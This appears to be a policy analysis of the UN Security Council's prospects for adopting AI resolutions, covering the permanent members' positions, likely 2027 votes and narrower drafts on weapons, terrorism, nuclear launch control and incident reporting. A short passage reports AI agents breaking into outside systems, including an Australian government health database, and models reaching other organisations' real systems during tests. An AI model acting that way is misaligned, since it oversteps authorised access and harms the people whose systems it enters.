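The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* reports figures from Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf. He said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but one per cent of its data storage and processing capacity, and that the internet reaches 38 per cent of the continent, against a world average of more than 68 per cent. Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism, and Attaf said that Africa refused to be a testing ground for new technology.

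The calls for rules were also broader than in 2024. Panama said an international framework was urgently needed to cover the development and deployment of AI and equal access to it, not only its use in war. Sierra Leone wanted global governance to limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to rise to the challenge of governing AI, as it had with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Poland, which had no seat, said the Council could lead on rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce them. The United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, and the debate produced no agreed text.

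On December 31, 2025, four members issued their joint statement on AI in the Council, which made no claims about governance.

Developing countries have enough votes on the Council to affect whether a resolution passes. In 2026 seven of the ten elected members (Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia) belonged to the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. If all seven abstained, a resolution would fail even if no permanent member vetoed it. The elected members change, but the UN allots their seats by region, so six or seven usually belong to the group. These governments would have little reason to vote for a resolution that contained only restrictions.

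### The French meeting of September 2026

By 2026 AI had become a routine subject at the UN. In that year's General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

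France held the Council presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting for September 23, which its foreign minister, Barrot, chaired. Earlier conveners had mostly taken the reason for bringing AI to the Council for granted, but France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. A drafter could use that argument to support a threat-to-peace finding, since it rests largely on dangers the Council already recognises. Barrot also urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting.

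The meeting followed several incidents. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in an earlier attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. That case crossed a border and involved a government, so it is better evidence of an international problem than the Hugging Face break-in, but it falls well short of a crisis between states.

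Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", wording that bears on Pakistan's 2004 objection to the use of Chapter VII. He also called for licensing of frontier AI. He told ambassadors that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he rejected their claim that competition prevents it.

The three company heads were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. In Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Amodei says that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Xinhua set out what each speaker proposed:

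| Speaker | On incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Amodei | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Verification of states' commitments; common testing standards; narrow agreements |
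| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did | More open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not hold all the power |

All four wanted some form of incident reporting, which gives it the broadest support of any duty among the experts and executives who have addressed the Council. Companies could start reporting before anyone settles what a frontier model is. The four differed on how much to disclose. Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, wanted the complete record of an agent's actions, which could reveal a good deal about how a developer's systems work. Altman stressed secure channels between governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts.

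According to the published accounts, none of the four asked for a Chapter VII resolution. Companies have an interest in international standards that they help write, so their support for reporting and testing is weak evidence that they would accept licensing or a limit on training. Altman went further than reporting, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe.

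### The Secretary-General and the nuclear comparison

Two months later, on November 24, Guterres addressed an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua, he asked for common baselines, independent oversight, and agreed methods for evaluating and verifying the risks of frontier systems. He also wanted the makers of AI to be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He warned of AI in weapons and in the control of nuclear arms, of falsehoods that make peace talks harder, and of an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. He told members that the Council had a special duty to keep that race from destabilising international peace.

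In September 2026 a candidate to succeed him as Secretary-General also drew the nuclear comparison, calling for nuclear-style regulation of AI. A Secretary-General can promote such an idea but has no vote in the Council. Candidates also need the Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto, so they have reason not to promise more than those members would tolerate. The IAEA was created by a treaty that states negotiated and ratified, and its inspectors work mainly under agreements that each country has signed. A nuclear-style regulator for AI would therefore probably need its own treaty, even if the Council later gave it extra powers.

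### Sharper meetings, few texts

The Council has discussed AI only somewhat more often since 2023. Its second formal meeting devoted to AI came seventeen months after the first, the third nine months later, and the fourth a year after that. The debate of November 2026 followed quickly, but its subject was technology in general.

The subject matter has changed more clearly. In 2023 the agenda ranged from deepfakes to peacekeeping, and Clark had to use old computer games to explain what an AI model was. In 2026 members discussed a particular break-in, and the head of the company affected was one of the speakers. Briefers now make proposals that could become clauses in a resolution, such as a definition of an incident.

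In July 2023 Guterres wanted states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start. Rules for commercial AI models will probably take longer, since states have not yet opened talks even on weapons that much of the UN membership wants to ban.

No resolution adopted by early December 2026 appears to have AI as its main subject. Some resolutions on other matters mention it, such as Resolution 2840, which includes an appeal on autonomous systems. Language on technology was one of the difficulties in the September 2026 talks on terrorism. Members evidently find it easier to add a sentence on AI to a resolution they already want than to adopt one about AI.

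Most of the institutions the speakers wanted are now under the General Assembly. Guterres's idea of a new body became an advisory board, whose work led to the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Assembly set up in August 2025. Bengio, who briefed the Council in 2025 as an academic, returned a year later as co-chair of that panel. The Council has therefore been a useful place to air proposals, and it now hears evidence from a body in which all states have a stake. The panel can tell members how serious the danger is but cannot oblige them to act.

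The choice of conveners may also slow agreement. The United States, South Korea and European countries arranged all the meetings listed above. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have mostly spoken at events on subjects others chose, and they have used their time to ask for computing power, training and money. No convener has yet offered them these in a draft.

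## How the permanent members would vote

A broad draft would combine clauses on training runs, chips, model weights, exports, testing and incident reports in one Chapter VII text. The permanent members have never voted on such a draft, so a forecast rests on what they have told the Council about AI since 2023 and on their votes on other general threats.

A government can object to the resolution because it thinks the Council should not handle AI at all, because it opposes the duties the text would impose, or because it distrusts the countries sponsoring it. Sponsors can rewrite the duties and recruit other governments to join them, but they can do little about the first objection, since only the Council can adopt a Council resolution.

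### Russia

Russia has objected to discussing AI in the Security Council since the Council's first meeting on the subject in July 2023. Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy ambassador, told that meeting that AI needed expert discussion in specialised bodies, which might take years. In December 2024 the Russian delegate called the Council the wrong format because the UN's Summit of the Future had already outlined where states would take up AI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

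Another deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, explained the position more fully in a speech on September 23, 2026, which the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ*. Repkin wanted states to discuss AI-assisted computer attacks in the Global Mechanism, which replaced a UN working group on information security. For military AI, he pointed to the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. Earlier that month, the group had agreed by consensus on a report that included a working definition of such weapons and measures for keeping them under human control.

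Neither body deals with the training of commercial models or the theft of their weights, so a drafter could argue that the Council would be filling a gap. Russia could answer that the General Assembly already has a dialogue on AI governance, an objection that no redraft would remove.

The objections to content are milder. Repkin thought that treating AI only as a risk was counterproductive, and said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control. He also wanted developing countries to have fair access to the technology. A text modelled on Resolution 1540 would already leave each state to write its own laws, and sponsors could add paragraphs on benefits and access fairly easily. But Repkin also wanted any dialogue to rest on consensus, which would give every government a veto. The Council can't offer that, because it decides by nine votes.

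He was bluntest about the sponsors, arguing that Western countries dominate the Council and would use it to lock in their lead in AI and impose their approach on everyone else. Sponsors from Africa, Asia and Latin America would weaken that argument, though it is hard to know how much of the objection would remain.

In September 2025 Russia's Polyansky told the Council that a race between rivals to develop AI might cause existential risks, as the arms race had (TASS, *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). On this one point, Russia's position is closer to Yoshua Bengio's than the US position is.

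### China

China has asked for a larger UN role in AI since the first meeting, when its ambassador, Zhang Jun, backed a central coordinating role for the organisation (South China Morning Post, *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*). Chinese officials seem mostly to mean the General Assembly when they say "the UN". In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The next day, at the launch of the Assembly's dialogue, he called the dialogue and the scientific panel a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China has also promoted a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China has never asked the Council to write rules, but it hasn't ruled the Council out, so it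 objects to the forum less strongly than Russia does.

In December 2024 China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*, 2024). In September 2026 he said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to Xinhua. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so Beijing would see a clause obliging all states to control chip exports as American policy turned into world law. It would see checks on cloud customers in much the same way.

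A ban on publishing model weights would cause a separate problem because it would fall heavily on Chinese developers. Fu urged countries to promote open-source models, which ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described as China's own approach.

Sponsors could cut all of these clauses. They could also build on the part of Fu's speech closest to Resolution 1540, in which he called for a firm crackdown on the misuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremists and transnational criminal gangs. In the same passage he asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders, which leaves some room for incident reporting.

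Fu's objection to sponsors resembles Russia's. He warned against exclusive "small circles" in technology that force other countries to take sides, and two years earlier he had objected to a few countries writing rules for the rest. China could settle that objection by helping to write the draft.

If the draft dropped chips, cloud customers and published weights to suit China, the remaining duties would still be a problem. They would mainly be to register training runs, test models, protect unpublished weights and report incidents, and most of that work would fall on American and Chinese companies. China already makes providers of public chatbots undergo a security assessment, but it hasn't said whether it would accept a foreign or international evaluator.

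### United States

The American position has changed most. Washington led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, adopted in March 2024. At a meeting that December chaired by Antony Blinken, James Kariuki, then Britain's deputy ambassador, thanked the United States for its leadership on governing AI (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

Even then the United States was not proposing binding rules. Blinken urged states to condemn malicious uses of AI, and cited a new network of government safety institutes and company promises to watermark AI-generated content. The Biden administration would have been willing to discuss a broad draft, but the draft might still have failed.

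The Trump administration took the opposite position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United Nations reported that he also called worries about "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation and argued that overregulation would make it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest".

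President Trump went further on September 22, 2026, when he told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". He also said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a ‘globalist scheme’*). The next day Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported.

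The administration objects to an outside body having a say over how it uses its power over AI companies, not to governments having that power. After Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down that month, Trump wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI firms. Roytburg notes that the Pentagon had earlier named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a rare step, and that the government had stalled the release of one of its models.

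This objection to the forum applies well beyond the Council. Yet the Council is the international body where the United States is best protected, because it can veto any resolution it dislikes. That protection ends once a resolution passes, because Russia or China could then veto a later president's attempt to repeal it.

Sponsors could meet some of the objections to content by taking out anything resembling a pause, leaving all testing to national authorities and giving the Committee no power over companies. They would have to keep the word "decides" for the resolution to be binding. Who sponsors it seems to matter little, since Kratsios rejected the idea at a meeting called by France, a US ally.

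The strongest evidence on the other side is that the United States and China have agreed a narrow arrangement on AI incidents, so Washington will accept some commitments it negotiates itself. The president, who alone instructs the ambassador, can also change his mind quickly after a serious accident. But on the record as of early December 2026, no American official had left an opening for a broad draft.

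### The United Kingdom and France

Britain and France are the most likely sponsors. In December 2024, France's delegate said the country's upcoming Paris summit would form a common foundation for governing AI. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot told the Council that the world must now regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. France's deputy ambassador had made a more modest request in 2024, asking the Council to consider AI when monitoring its sanctions.

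Britain has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the September 2026 meeting that governments could not leave it to the companies to prevent disaster. He said Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

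All five permanent members belong to the G20, which decides by consensus, so any member can hold up an agreed text even without a formal veto. Its declarations are not binding. The plan could produce wording for a later resolution, as the G8 principles of 2002 did for Resolution 1540. It could also delay one, because the UK may not want to lose a Security Council vote while it is asking the US to sign something in Manchester.

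Neither Britain nor France objects to using the Security Council, but both might object to a resolution's content, particularly any duty on "public" bodies that covered their defence laboratories. Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, partly because it found too little in it on national security. The European Union, to which France belongs, opposed the General Assembly committee's AI text in November 2026. A draft rewritten to please China could therefore lose French support.

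Still, the worst to expect from them is an abstention. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989.

### Two drafts on general threats

Russia vetoed both of the recent drafts that come closest to a general rule on a new danger.

| | Climate and security | Weapons in outer space |
|---|---|---|
| Date of vote | December 13, 2021 | April 24, 2024 |
| Sponsors | Ireland and Niger | United States and Japan |
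| In favour | 12 | 13 |
| Against | Russia, India | Russia |
| Abstaining | China | China |
| Main aim | Bring climate risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict | Keep nuclear weapons out of orbit |

In 2021 Russia objected to both the forum and the content of the draft. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that it turned a scientific and economic question into a political one and drew attention away from the real causes of conflicts. India, an elected member without a veto, also voted no and preferred to leave the subject to the UN climate talks. China was unhappy with the text but abstained.

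In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate and security that 113 states had sponsored and that Niger, which faced both drought and insurgency, had helped to write. The vote is a discouraging precedent for a drafter who hopes to answer Repkin by finding sponsors in the global South. The Council hasn't adopted a general resolution on climate since. Supporters have instead put climate language into texts on particular countries and made joint pledges in their own names.

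The space draft had a much firmer legal basis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined, already bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The draft affirmed that duty and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. But two months earlier American officials had said that Russia was developing such a weapon, which Moscow denied, so the Russians took the draft as an accusation. Nebenzia called the vote a spectacle and asked why the sponsors wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction in space.

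Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover weapons of every kind, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. In May Russia put forward its own draft, which failed by the same count. That December the General Assembly adopted a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space by a very large majority, giving the rule political support but no new legal force.

Neither draft invoked Chapter VII or placed a duty on private companies, whereas a broad draft on AI would do both. The comparison is still imperfect, because both votes took place when relations between Russia and the West were very poor and the United States supported both drafts.

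Counting vetoes also understates the problem, because sponsors often give up before a vote. In 2020 Germany prepared a resolution on climate and security but never tabled it, reportedly because the first Trump administration would have blocked it. A broad AI draft could likewise be dropped before a vote.

### Why a permanent member abstains

Abstaining lets a permanent member show that it dislikes a resolution without taking the blame for blocking it. A member is more likely to abstain when the duties place little burden on it, when the countries most affected want the resolution, or when another permanent member is going to veto it anyway.

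China abstained in 2021 and 2024 knowing that Russia would vote no, so its own vote did not affect the outcome. We can't tell from these abstentions how China would have voted alone. Russia joined every veto that China cast from 2000 to the end of 2025.

In March 2011, after the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, Russia and China abstained on Resolution 1973, which authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. Russia later complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow the government. The case supports the idea that a regional request can persuade a permanent member to abstain instead of vetoing, but it also made Russia warier of loose wording. Russia would closely examine a clause telling states to take "appropriate effective measures" against dangerous AI.

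In March 2024 the United States abstained on Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza, and then called it non-binding, which many other governments disputed. It could likewise abstain on an AI resolution and then deny that the duties applied to it. The resolution would then lose much of its point, because so many frontier AI companies are American. The US abstention on Resolution 2840 in December 2026 is weak evidence of flexibility, because that resolution's sentence on AI was only an appeal.

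Russia might abstain on a broad AI draft if African and Asian governments asked for the text and it avoided cyber and military matters. China might abstain, or even vote yes, if the export clauses were removed. The United States would need a draft that put almost no new duties on American developers, which a broad draft can't do.

### Counting nine votes in 2027

The draft also needs nine votes. Five elected members leave at the end of 2026. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe will replace them on January 1, 2027, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*. Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay through 2027.

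The guesses below assume that France and Britain sponsor a broad draft that includes some money and training for developing countries. Much of the evidence on the new members comes from the campaign priorities collected in Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026).

| Member | Likely vote | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom | Yes | Sponsors |
| Austria, Latvia, Portugal | Yes | EU members that already apply the AI Act; Austria also campaigned on regulating new weapons technology |
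| Trinidad and Tobago | Probably yes | Made AI and security one of its three campaign priorities |
| Liberia | Leaning yes | Its ambassador warned in September 2026 that hesitation could end in catastrophe |
| Kyrgyzstan | Open | Its president asked for international AI standards in 2025, but it is a military ally of Russia |
| Colombia | Open | A new president took office in August 2026 |
| Bahrain | Open | Hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet |
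| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Open | Relies on American mediation in its conflict with Rwanda |
| Zimbabwe | Leaning towards abstention | Cautious about sanctions and outside pressure |
| China, Russia, United States | Not yes | Their statements since 2024 |

This gives six fairly safe votes. The three African members, which usually coordinate their positions, would bring the total to the nine needed. If all three abstained, the sponsors would need Bahrain, Colombia and Kyrgyzstan to all vote yes. A yes from China would make nine votes much easier to reach, both by adding a vote and by reassuring governments that don't want to choose between Beijing and Washington.

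Zimbabwe may be the hardest of the African three to win. Security Council Report expects it to stress dialogue and non-interference. Its own leaders also nearly came under Council sanctions in July 2008, when a draft resolution won nine votes but Russia and China vetoed it. The sponsors would have to persuade Zimbabwe that a resolution without penalties would not lead to penalties later, a worry Pakistan had about Resolution 1540.

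Pressure from Washington could also reduce the votes in favour. Bahrain and the Congo have strong reasons not to annoy the United States over a text it is going to veto anyway. A sponsor seeking the moral weight of a large majority, as with the thirteen votes on space, might get only eight. That is one short of the nine needed for adoption, so there would be no veto to explain.

The Council is also poorly placed to set up a new committee. In early June 2026 its members still hadn't agreed on who would chair the existing committees that year. Security Council Report found the permanent members increasingly sceptical of thematic work and of prevention, and a committee on AI would involve both.

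### What a debate after a veto can do

Under a rule that Liechtenstein led through the General Assembly in April 2022, the Assembly must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, as UN News' *Security Council’s veto power is ‘poster child’ of global gridlock, says Baerbock* (2025) explains. The debate does not override the veto. Russia vetoed the climate draft four months before the rule was adopted, but after vetoing the space draft it had to defend itself before the whole Assembly in May 2024.

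The rule has not made vetoes rare. Security Council Report's *In Hindsights* (2026) counts seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. Russia cast four of the vetoes, the United States three and China one. In 2025, Russia cast two vetoes on Ukraine and the United States two on Gaza, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A government willing to face the Assembly over a war is unlikely to be deterred by having to face it over model testing.

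The rule could still help the sponsors after a veto. Every government could speak about their text on a fixed date, and the sponsors could then offer the same duties to the Assembly as recommendations. The Assembly's response might disappoint them, though. When an Assembly committee voted on AI in November 2026, 57 states voted no, so a permanent member that vetoed an AI draft might have more support than Russia had when it vetoed a draft on space.

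### The prospects of a broad draft

Judging by voting record alone, Russia would be the most likely to block a broad draft, since it vetoed two weaker texts on general threats. All five American vetoes in 2024 and 2025 concerned Israel and the Palestinians. But in June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia that it supported, because it wanted its peacekeepers exempted from the authority of the International Criminal Court.

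Statements on AI point more clearly to opposition from the United States. Russia says it welcomes dialogue between states but objects to the venue. China says it wants global rules, though it dislikes who is writing them. The American president has rejected any international oversight of AI. The duties would also burden the United States far more than Russia, which has no frontier AI developer.

At least one veto is therefore very likely, and the United States may now be the firmest opponent. If it made its position known early, Russia and China could abstain, blame the Americans and save their own objections for later. A change in the American position would then not guarantee that the draft passed, because only then would the sponsors find out whether Russia and China had meant what they said about the forum.

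## Narrower drafts that might avoid a veto

Sponsors who expect a veto on a broad text can narrow it to one danger or one kind of actor, which gives each permanent member less to object to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommended a similar approach to the Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua, he asked for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

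That ban would change little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to forbid private groups to do so. The convention lacks a way to check that members comply. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol for more than six years, until the United States rejected it in July 2001. Amodei also asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Those systems would add much more than the ban but would be much harder to agree on.

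Other narrow drafts force a similar choice. Five are specific enough to judge: those on AI used to make weapons of mass destruction, terrorist use of AI, human control of nuclear launches, notification of serious incidents, and theft of model weights.

### AI and weapons of mass destruction

The simplest text would bar non-State actors from using AI to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Few governments would want to explain a vote against it, and China has already asked for a crackdown on terrorists who misuse AI. The United States also has a reason to agree. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance. An American ambassador could present a text on AI and biological weapons as part of that plan, without raising the broader question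 of how to govern AI.

Russia is the most likely to cause problems. It has accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, and in November 2022 it asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. China voted with Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. Russia could use talks on a weapons text to bring the accusation back, and the sponsors would have to spend time keeping it out of the draft.

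The sponsors may not need a new resolution, because Council members could bring AI into the existing 1540 system in more than one way. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit anyone from helping a non-State actor get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whatever tools the helper uses. Punzi points to passages in two later resolutions, 2325 of 2016 and 2663 of 2022, about people who might exploit rapid advances in science and technology to spread such weapons. Resolution 2325 also called on states to take these advances into account when they carry out Resolution 1540, and asked the 1540 Committee to take note of them.

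| Route | Who has to agree | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the 1540 Committee | In practice, all fifteen members | An agreed reading of existing duties |
| A resolution after the Committee's next full review, due before December 2027 | Nine members, with no veto | A new duty, inside a text that members expect to negotiate anyway |
| A separate resolution on AI and weapons | Nine members, with no veto | The same duty, with more publicity and a new argument about whether AI belongs in the Council |

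Working through the Committee is the quickest option. It keeps a standard table of each country's laws, and it could add a line on whether those laws cover help given through AI models. Nobody would have to vote on AI in public. But any member could block the change, and a state that ignored the new line would break no new rule.

The Committee's review looks like a more promising occasion to add a rule about software than the renewal of its mandate, which isn't due until November 2032. Resolution 2325 came out of the 2016 review, so there is a precedent for using a review to update the text.

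Whichever route the sponsors choose, a bare ban on use would add almost nothing. To reach companies that release general-purpose models without testing their knowledge of pathogens, the draft needs a clause on safeguards:

> *Decides* that all States shall require anyone who offers an AI model to the public to take appropriate effective measures to prevent it from giving non-State actors substantial help in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

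This clause would justify a new resolution but would lose some of the easy votes. The United States would have to regulate its own developers. China would ask what counts as an effective measure for an open model, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The sponsors could answer that "appropriate" leaves this to each government, but then the duty might require very little in the countries where it matters most.

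The factual case has become stronger since Punzi wrote. Punzi reported that in late 2023 OpenAI rated the risk that its models would help someone create such weapons as low, meaning that they offered about as much help as a search engine. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating its newest agent as highly capable in biology and had added safeguards to match. A company's rating of its own product does not prove that a novice could make a weapon with it, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that the danger is imaginary.

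Neither version covers loss of control, cyberattacks or a state's own weapons programme. The draft with safeguards would place a duty on frontier developers, but the duty would cover only their models' responses to the public.

### Terrorist use of AI

The Council has more machinery for terrorism than for any other subject, so a terrorism draft would start with a committee, an expert staff and agreed wording. In Resolution 1373 it ordered states to suppress support for terrorists, including the supply of weapons. It also called on them to share information about how terrorist groups use communications technologies. A drafter could extend this with one clause:

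> *Decides* that all States shall make it a criminal offence to supply an AI model, compute or related services to any person or group, knowing that the recipient will use them to plan or carry out a terrorist act.

The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee has already worked on related subjects. In October 2022 it met in India and adopted the Delhi Declaration, which led to non-binding guidance on terrorists' use of drones, online platforms and new payment methods.

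On September 11, 2026, the whole Council agreed on a presidential statement on terrorism. Members expressed deep concern over terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and drones, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). They also acknowledged that technology may help fight terrorism, and stressed that states need to cooperate against the misuse of technology.

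It is less certain that the statement mentions AI. Xinhua's account does not. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, a report from an Indian news agency, quotes a passage that lists AI beside drones, satellites and social media, but attributes it to a press statement. The passage reads more like a summary of the meeting than text that fifteen governments negotiated. A drafter should take the wording from the official document and not assume that the Council has already agreed to name AI.

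The statement creates no duties, but it is useful because all five permanent members accepted a link between terrorism and new technology a few months before any resolution would come up. However, Global Issues reported that members had also disagreed over references to specific groups.

A resolution would bring that dispute back, because the UN has no agreed general definition of terrorism. China asked in September for action against "extremist forces" and criminal gangs as well as terrorists, according to 尚 and 谭. Britain and France would probably resist the word "extremist", since some governments use it for peaceful opponents. The United States might worry about its companies' liability, so the sample clause requires the supplier to know what the recipient intends. If the sponsors changed "knowing" to "having reason to know", every chatbot provider would have to think about whom it was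 serving.

Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, told reporters in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI to plan and carry out operations and to organise supplies, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute is starting a project on the subject at a new centre on AI and security, which has received money from all five permanent members. Funding the centre doesn't commit them to anything, but it suggests that none of the five considers the subject off limits.

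The draft's weakness is that terrorists do most of this with ordinary commercial tools. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate propaganda or plan a route would be no more dangerous with a frontier model. The clause would help prosecutors after an attack or a foiled plot, but it would not affect how anyone trains, tests, stores or releases a frontier model. A developer that never knowingly deals with terrorists would not have to do anything.

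### Human control of nuclear launches

A draft requiring human control over nuclear launches would apply to the permanent members' own forces, which Resolution 1540 mostly leaves alone. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had gone a little further in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing such decisions as well as carrying them out. Russia had made no matching pledge when Biden and Xi met.

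In other forums the nuclear powers have been much less willing. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. More than a hundred states voted for it, but none of the five permanent members did, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

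The two records are easier to reconcile than they look. The United States opposed a text that would have put its nuclear forces under discussion by states that have none, a few years after making much the same promise in its own words. The sponsors of a Council draft could use that preference. In Resolution 984 of April 1995, the Council took note of separate statements in which each of the five had promised not to use nuclear weapons against most states without them. The vote was unanimous, since no member had to accept anyone else's wording. An AI text could follow the same plan:

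> *Affirms* that human beings must take every decision to use nuclear weapons, and *takes note* of the statements in which each nuclear-weapon State has undertaken to keep such decisions under human control.

The draft uses the term "nuclear-weapon State" because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies it only to the Council's five permanent members, so the text would avoid implying that India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan has a recognised right to its arsenal. The pledge would therefore not cover those four, although one of them might be under more pressure than Russia or the United States to automate a small force that an enemy could destroy quickly.

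Russia would have to make its own statement first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if a strike had killed the leadership. People who worked on it say a crew in a bunker still had to take part, so Moscow could probably say that Perimeter meets the test, though it might prefer not to discuss the matter. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China and announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). That makes a joint text among the three easier to imagine than it was in the winter of 2025.

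Even a unanimous text would leave out most of the ways in which AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Geiss said that the margin for human judgment is narrowing in the nuclear field too, because AI is spreading into early warning, reconnaissance and information gathering. Under the sample clause, a president with six minutes to decide would still count as in control of the decision even if an AI system had filled the screen with false missile tracks. The 2022 wording would cover that use of AI but the Lima wording would not, so a sponsor who wanted the text to have more effect should start from the word "informing".

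The draft has nothing to say about commercial models, and outsiders could not check whether anyone was keeping the promise.

### Notification of serious AI incidents

More people have asked the Council for incident reporting than for any other duty, and it is the only duty in this group on which Washington and Beijing have their own arrangement. The arrangement was announced about a week after the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday, September 20, 2026. The system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. This probably helped, since China would otherwise have had to answer for AI incidents without getting anything on export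 controls.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended that Friday without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), so the understanding consists of two parallel statements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House said the two countries would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese State Council announced the same channel and dialogue but used the term "AI".

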